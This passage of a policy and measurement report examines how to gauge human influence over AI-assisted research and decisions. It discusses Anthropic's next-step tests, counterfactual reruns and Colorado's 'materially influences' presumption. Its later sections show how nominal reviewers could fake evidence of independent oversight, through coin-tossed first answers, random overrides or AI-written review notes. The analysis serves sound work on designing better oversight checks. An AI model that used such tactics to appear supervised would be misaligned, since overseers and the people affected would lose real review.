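The company looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It then showed various Claude models the work up to each detour and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

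Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model in April 2026 won 64%. With 129 moments, chance alone could move the second figure by about 8 points in either direction.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like, because it deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If these two kinds of moment covered all research work, and the 20% applied to the newest model, Claude would win more than half of all comparisons only if the first kind made up at least about two-thirds of them. That seems unlikely at a successful laboratory, so the 64% is better evidence that newer models have improved on older ones than that they outperform researchers.

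Anthropic added the second set of moments to check whether the judge was biased. The low score shows that the judge does not always favour Claude's suggestions, but it can't rule out a smaller bias, and people did not judge the same moments. The researcher's step also had a known result, but nobody carried out Claude's suggestion, so the judge had to imagine where it would have led. Researchers in Dane County had a similar problem, because they could not see what people on cash bail would have done if released.

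The research group Epoch AI did carry out the agents' ideas in an independent test (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement reported in that paper, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This test probably errs in the opposite direction from Anthropic's main one, because Epoch AI compared the agents with a human success, and Anthropic compared Claude with cases where humans had taken a detour.

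### From a touch rate to a measure of influence

A company could start by saving the agent's version of each change before anyone edits it, then logging whether the person set the goal, gave an instruction partway through, edited the code, rejected it or only approved it. It could then divide the 88% by what people did, and any rubber-stamping would be in the approval-only group.

Open-source maintainers already want information of this kind. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Roy (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience and found that they would put effort into AI-written changes that came with a rationale, evidence of testing and someone who would maintain the code. But a person can ask an AI to write the rationale, so a record of what the person changed is harder to fake.

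Even an accurate record would not show whether an instruction mattered, because the agent might have done the same thing without it. To find out, the company could return the agent to the moment before the instruction and let it continue without it. Agents do not do exactly the same thing twice, so the company would have to run the task several times each way:

influence of an instruction = share of runs with a given result when the agent gets the instruction − share when it does not

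Suppose a program keeps crashing, and an engineer tells the agent to find the cause instead of just restarting the program. The agent fixes the cause in 16 of 20 runs with the instruction and in 4 of 20 runs without it, so the instruction's influence is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. A message like "looks good, carry on" would also count as one touch, but its influence would probably be close to zero.

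With 20 runs each way, chance could shift the difference by about 25 points, so the company would need to pool many instructions to detect smaller effects. It would also have to use the agent version that did the original work. This seems manageable if it reruns only a random sample of changes. Anthropic has already done part of this in its next-step test, where it rewinds a session and asks for a different step. It would only have to let the agent carry out that step and compare the results.

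The effect of the original request is harder to test, because without it there may be no task. In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer gives Claude a report of an overnight failure and tells it to fix the problem. The company could replace the engineer with a rule that forwards every such report. If Claude made the same repair, the engineer's message started the work but did not affect how Claude did it. When a request involves real choices, the company could ask a second engineer to write a request from the same facts and see how much the result changes.

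### The three reviewers as code reviewers

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 code changes, and for each there are two possible fixes, one of them right. As in the benefits office, the agent chooses the right fix 900 times, and the three reviewers behave the same way. A reviewer who disagrees with the agent writes the other fix by hand. All the fixes are equally long.

| Reviewer | Authorship share of AI | Touch rate | Changes that would differ without the reviewer | AI's fix better when the two differ | Right fixes |
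|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 100% | 100% | 0 | – | 900 |
| Random overrider | 92% | 100% | 80 | 90% | 836 |
| Independent reviewer | 92% | 100% | 80 | 25% | 940 |

The touch rate is the same for the copier, the random overrider and the independent reviewer. The authorship share distinguishes only the copier from the other two. Rerunning the work without the reviewer doesn't distinguish the random overrider from the independent reviewer, but comparing judgments does.

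The choice of cases can easily distort that comparison. Of the 1,000 fixes, the independent reviewer gets 60 wrong, and the AI gets 20 of those right. A tester who looked only at those 60 would never find the AI worse than the reviewer, while one who looked only at the other 940 would find it worse in 60 and never better. A fair comparison needs a random sample of all 1,000.

### Who defines the figures and who checks them

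Both companies have something to gain from their figures. Google's report concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated its research and development from end to end and that people remain involved, and a high touch rate supports that reassuring conclusion. Anthropic sells coding agents, so a high authorship share is good advertising. The company also argues for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and evidence of rapid automation supports that argument. These interests don't mean the figures are wrong, but each company chose what to count.

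Anthropic has made the most progress towards a common measure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, and uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy, according to 吕 (2026) in a Chinese news report, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. At AL3 the AI collaborates, and at AL4 it leads while a person sets a high-level goal, checks the work and makes the final decision. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

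Anthropic reports no fully autonomous work, while Google reports that agents made 11.9% of changes alone. Anthropic rated research and development work and Google counted code changes, so these results don't show that Google has automated more. Anthropic accepts that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective, and that comparing companies requires a common method and outside checks. Like the touch rate, the scale at AL4 doesn't separate a person who checks every result carefully from one who accepts every result unread, since both could be working with an AI that leads.

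Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can verify such figures, but the public may see only part of the evidence. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them.

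Access did lead to some disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator who checks figures on human input should also choose which changes and moments to examine, because Anthropic's own test gave 64% or 20% depending on which moments the company picked.

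## Colorado's test for when an AI output influences a decision

No law told Google and Anthropic how to count human input, but employers, lenders and landlords in Colorado will soon have less choice. A state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 applies when a computer's output "materially influences" an important decision about a person. Under the Attorney General's rules, if an organisation looked at an output before deciding, that output counts as an influence unless the organisation can show otherwise.

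Most of the measures in earlier sections estimate how much the person determined the outcome, while the law's test is how much the software did. The two amounts don't have to add up to 100%. If a caseworker reads the whole file and then moves halfway towards the AI's estimate, both the caseworker and the AI have influenced the result.

### What the law covers and when it starts

Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists draft rules on 11 August and a public hearing on 26 October. The state issued a revised draft on 6 October, and the Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November.

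The Attorney General, the only official who can enforce the law, cannot do so yet. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to challenge the 2024 law. Staney (2026), in the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and that the adopted rules were still not final on 3 December.

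The law covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, health care, insurance, and essential government services and public benefits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The benefits office in the earlier examples makes decisions of this kind. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a negligible (de minimis) factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

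The technology only has to process personal data and compute an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision, even if most people would not call it AI. A fixed formula like the one in Dane County would seem to qualify, although the law does not cover bail. The act, as passed by the Colorado General Assembly, excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, and tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. The exclusion for summaries leaves a gap, because a summary can also influence a decision.

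When the law applies and an organisation turns a person down, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The person can ask for more information, correct wrong data and request a human review.

### Which outputs trigger the presumption

The August draft set out three conditions for presuming influence, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). They applied to any output that limited the options, set a threshold or produced something like a score, ranking or recommendation:

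- The output was about the person whose case it was.
- The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or someone used it to screen the data that the decision-maker saw.
- It was consistent with the outcome.

The screening clause matters for people the decision-maker never hears about. The department's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* describe an employer whose software picks ten of 87 applicants for interview. A manager who meets only those ten may never see a score for the other 77, but under the August wording the presumption would still cover their rejections.

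The adopted rule seems simpler. As Staney quotes it, an output triggers the presumption if it gives a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the organisation using the tool reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Because the wording refers to review by the organisation, a score that only a colleague of the decision-maker saw might count too.

The presumption of influence probably no longer requires the output and the outcome to agree. Staney's account of the trigger does not include agreement, and in their hiring example the rules presume influence because the decision-maker saw the score. The rules also list a decision that went against the output as evidence for the organisation, which would be unnecessary if such a decision never triggered the presumption. This last point is weak, though, because one version of the August draft required agreement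 and also listed disagreement as evidence.

In the hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The law presumes that the score influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no evidence to rebut it with.

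Many real cases fall between these two. Suppose 45 people apply, and the manager interviews only the five with the highest scores, then hires one. The employer could probably show that the manager independently reviewed the four who were interviewed and rejected. It would struggle to show this for the other 40, because the manager ruled them out by score alone. The law can therefore treat some decisions in a single hire as a person's own and others not.

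### How small an influence is too small to count

Colorado proposed two versions of the test in August. Both used the same presumption, but they differed in what counts as a negligible factor and in how an organisation could prove that an output was negligible.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A negligible factor | Has only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact | Is not a substantial factor |
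| When other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count if they played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence for the organisation | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, went against it or applied a documented cut-off | The decision-maker had the authority and knowledge to decide, and reviewed substantial other information that was consistent with the outcome |

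Standard 1 also allowed other persuasive evidence of independent judgment. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, organisations would find Standard 2 easier to satisfy, given how they use these tools today.

The difference matters when a score has a small weight but changes the outcome. For example, an employer might rank candidates by a total in which the interview counts for 80% and the AI's score for 20%.

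| Candidate | Interview | AI score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 74 |
| B | 72 | 60 | 69.6 |

B did better in the interview, but A gets the job because of the AI score. Under Standard 1 the score counts because its impact was not trivial. Under Standard 2 the employer could argue that the interview played a significantly larger role, so the score was negligible and the law does not apply. The employer would be right that the interview carried more weight, but B would have got the job without the score.

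The October draft adopted Standard 2. Most of the evidence that Staney lists from the adopted rules comes from Standard 2, but one item, a decision against the output, comes from Standard 1, and another, about having enough time, is new.

### The objections from business and the case for a low threshold

The strongest business objection was to the condition about agreement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, from September, argued that Standard 1 would apply to people who had reached the same answer independently, from separate evidence. The revised draft kept the condition, so Crenshaw (2026) repeated the objection for the Chamber in October, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writing that the condition "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

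A person and an AI can agree often without either influencing the other. If each gets 90% of yes-or-no decisions right and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of cases. If both improve to 95%, they agree on 90.5%. Under the October draft, the more accurate they both were, the more often the state would have presumed that the AI was responsible. The independent reviewer at the benefits office agrees with 920 of 1,000 recommendations, none of which changed a decision.

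However, dropping the condition on its own widens the presumption to also cover decisions that went against the output. The Chamber instead asked the state to replace the condition with the evidence that Standard 2 accepts, so that an output would count only if that evidence was missing. If the adopted rule works as Staney describes, it no longer treats agreement as suspicious, but the organisation has more to prove.

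The Chamber also relied on the statute's requirement that an output "affect the outcome". On this reading, the law doesn't cover a score that merely matched what the manager would have decided anyway. But the statute lists scoring and recommending among the ways of affecting an outcome, so the state can reasonably presume an effect when an organisation uses a score. The first reading depends on whether each decision would have been different without the output, while the second depends on how the organisation works.

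CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, said Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's and could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations. AFSA (2026), a trade group for lenders, warned that businesses might have two months or less to prepare after the requirements were settled, which it said was too short to set up a review function with qualified reviewers, training, records and access to the primary evidence. The suspension of enforcement gives businesses more time, but it is not known how much.

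One argument for a low threshold is that the employer has the records. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, while the employer knows which scores the manager saw and can keep notes on what else the manager read. If the applicant had to prove influence, the law would rarely apply. Another argument is that covering too few decisions could do more harm than covering too many. An organisation that the law covers unnecessarily has to send an explanation and offer a review, but someone the law wrongly leaves out may never learn that a score was involved, and so may never ask for it to be corrected. Staney also points out that the presumption decides only whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

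There is also evidence that people who do a proper review can still be swayed by an AI. The physicians in the heart-sound trial listened to every recording and had the training and authority to disagree with the AI, yet they abandoned some correct diagnoses after seeing its wrong advice. A hospital could provide most of the evidence needed under Standard 2 for those cases.

Consumer groups thought the drafts were too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. Its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility.

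### What the evidence would prove about three reviewers

Most of the evidence an organisation can offer resembles one of the measures in earlier sections and has the same weakness. The last row comes from Standard 1 and is not in Staney's list from the adopted rules, but it would presumably still help show that a review was independent.

| Evidence | Similar measure | How to produce it without judgment |
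|---|---|---|
| Independent review of substantial other information | Touch rate | Open the file, then follow the score |
| Enough time | Audits of approval speed | Wait before clicking |
| Authority to conduct a review | Degree of responsibility | Have the power and never use it |
| Expertise in the subject | Accuracy without the AI | Be able to judge the case, but copy |
| A decision against the output | Override rate | Reverse a few recommendations at random |
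| A judgment recorded before seeing the output | Switch fraction | Toss a coin |

Time, authority and expertise are worth requiring, since a reviewer could hardly judge an AI's recommendation without them. But an office can give all three to a reviewer who still just copies the recommendation.

A decision against the output is better evidence that the AI had no influence when it comes from the independent reviewer, but not when it comes from the random overrider, who also makes 80 such decisions out of 1,000. On average, 36 of those are refusals of qualified applicants whom the AI recommended approving. If the AI had recommended refusing one of these applicants, the same chance reversal would have produced an approval. The recommendation therefore determined the outcome even though the decision went against it. The office could use the reversal as evidence that the AI had no influence, and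 the applicant might then lose the right to an explanation.

If a reviewer's general record counts as evidence, randomly overriding the AI a few times a month would help defend every approval and refusal. But the presumption applies to particular decisions, so the more natural reading is that the evidence must concern the decision in dispute. On that reading, an override in one case would not help defend any other.

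It is also unclear how far a decision has to depart from the output. A teacher in the Greek experiment who raised the harsh mark only from 5 to 6 departed from the suggestion but was still strongly influenced by it.

Independent judgment is harder to fake when people record their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation, but only if someone compares that answer with the final decision. If the copier tosses a coin for each first answer, about 500 will match the AI's recommendation by luck, and in those files the copier will appear to have reached the AI's answer beforehand. In the other 500, the copier will have switched to the AI's answer every time. An investigator who looked at all the files would spot this immediately, but one who looked at a single complaint would have an even chance of being fooled.

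Of the test's items, an independent review of other information comes closest to judgment, and it depends on what the organisation records. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October, asks for records of what reviewers considered. A log of opened documents would catch a reviewer who reads nothing, but not one who reads the documents and then follows the score regardless. An AI could also write convincing notes for either reviewer.

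An office could offer stronger evidence by testing its reviewers. It could plant errors and count how many they catch, or hide the recommendation on a random half of the files and show that the decisions stay the same. According to Crenshaw, the October draft accepted "other contemporaneous evidence", which might include such a test. But the test would show how a reviewer behaves on average, while the rules concern individual decisions. An investigator would have to combine the results with evidence about each decision, for example by giving more weight to a reviewer's notes on a file if that reviewer caught most of the planted errors.

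### Cut-offs that people set

Under the drafts, a threshold produced by the software could trigger the presumption, but a documented cut-off that the organisation applied consistently, such as a minimum grade average, was evidence against influence. Treating the cut-off this way makes sense if the software only applies a rule that people chose. The Chamber wanted the state to entirely exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, arguing that these tools have no discretion.

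In the carer's case, such an exemption could let the benefits office point to its published income limits and say that people had decided the matter, even though the refusal happened because the formula left out the carer rule. An exemption for human rules would have to depend on whether the software applies the rules correctly, and someone would need to check that.

### A second review without AI

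Human reviews under the law also produce a kind of evidence missing from the list above. A person who asks for a review should get one within 45 days, and under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in it. Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring review by a trained person with the authority to override the decision. The August draft limited the right to human review to what is commercially reasonable.

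If the benefits office recorded the outcomes of these reviews, it would have two human decisions on the same file, the second made without AI help. Suppose that every applicant the copier refused asked for a review, and that someone with judgment as good as the independent reviewer's did each review without seeing the recommendation.

| First reviewer | Refusals | Refusals that the second reviewer would reverse |
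|---|---|---|
| Copier | 500 | 40 |
| Random overrider | 500 | About 74 |
| Independent reviewer | 500 | 0, if the two judge alike |

The reversal rate distinguishes all three, and the office would not need to know the right answers. People with a good case are probably more likely to ask for a review, so the rate would be higher among requests than among all refusals. The office could correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of refusals, but that would not detect wrongful approvals, which nobody asks to have reviewed. To compare reviewers, the office would also need to give them similar files, as courts do when they assign judges at random.

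### Tests in California and the EU

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, but human involvement can more easily take a tool outside them. They apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who understands the output well enough to use it, analyses it together with other information relevant to the case, and has the power to decide differently as a result.

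The hiring manager in Colorado's example would meet all three parts of California's test, so California's rules would not apply to the AI score, whereas in Colorado the employer would first have to rebut a presumption. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" would fail the second part of California's test, because clicking is not analysis, but California has no presumption that would make the business prove that its reviewers do more. California's rules also leave out smaller companies and non-profits, which Colorado's law covers.

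In a 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that putting a person into the process does not make the oversight effective, and that a nominal reviewer can give false reassurance. On that view, oversight cannot work without the time, authority and expertise in Colorado's test, but an organisation that provides them has not shown that its oversight works.

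The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the agency gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision, so the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions did not apply to it. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

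The SCHUFA ruling holds the company that produces a score responsible when others rely on it heavily, whereas Colorado's presumption concerns the organisation that uses the score. As evidence of reliance, the EU's Court of Justice cited a German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. That is an agreement rate for one kind of recommendation, and it would be the same if loan officers had studied every application and found that the low scores were right.
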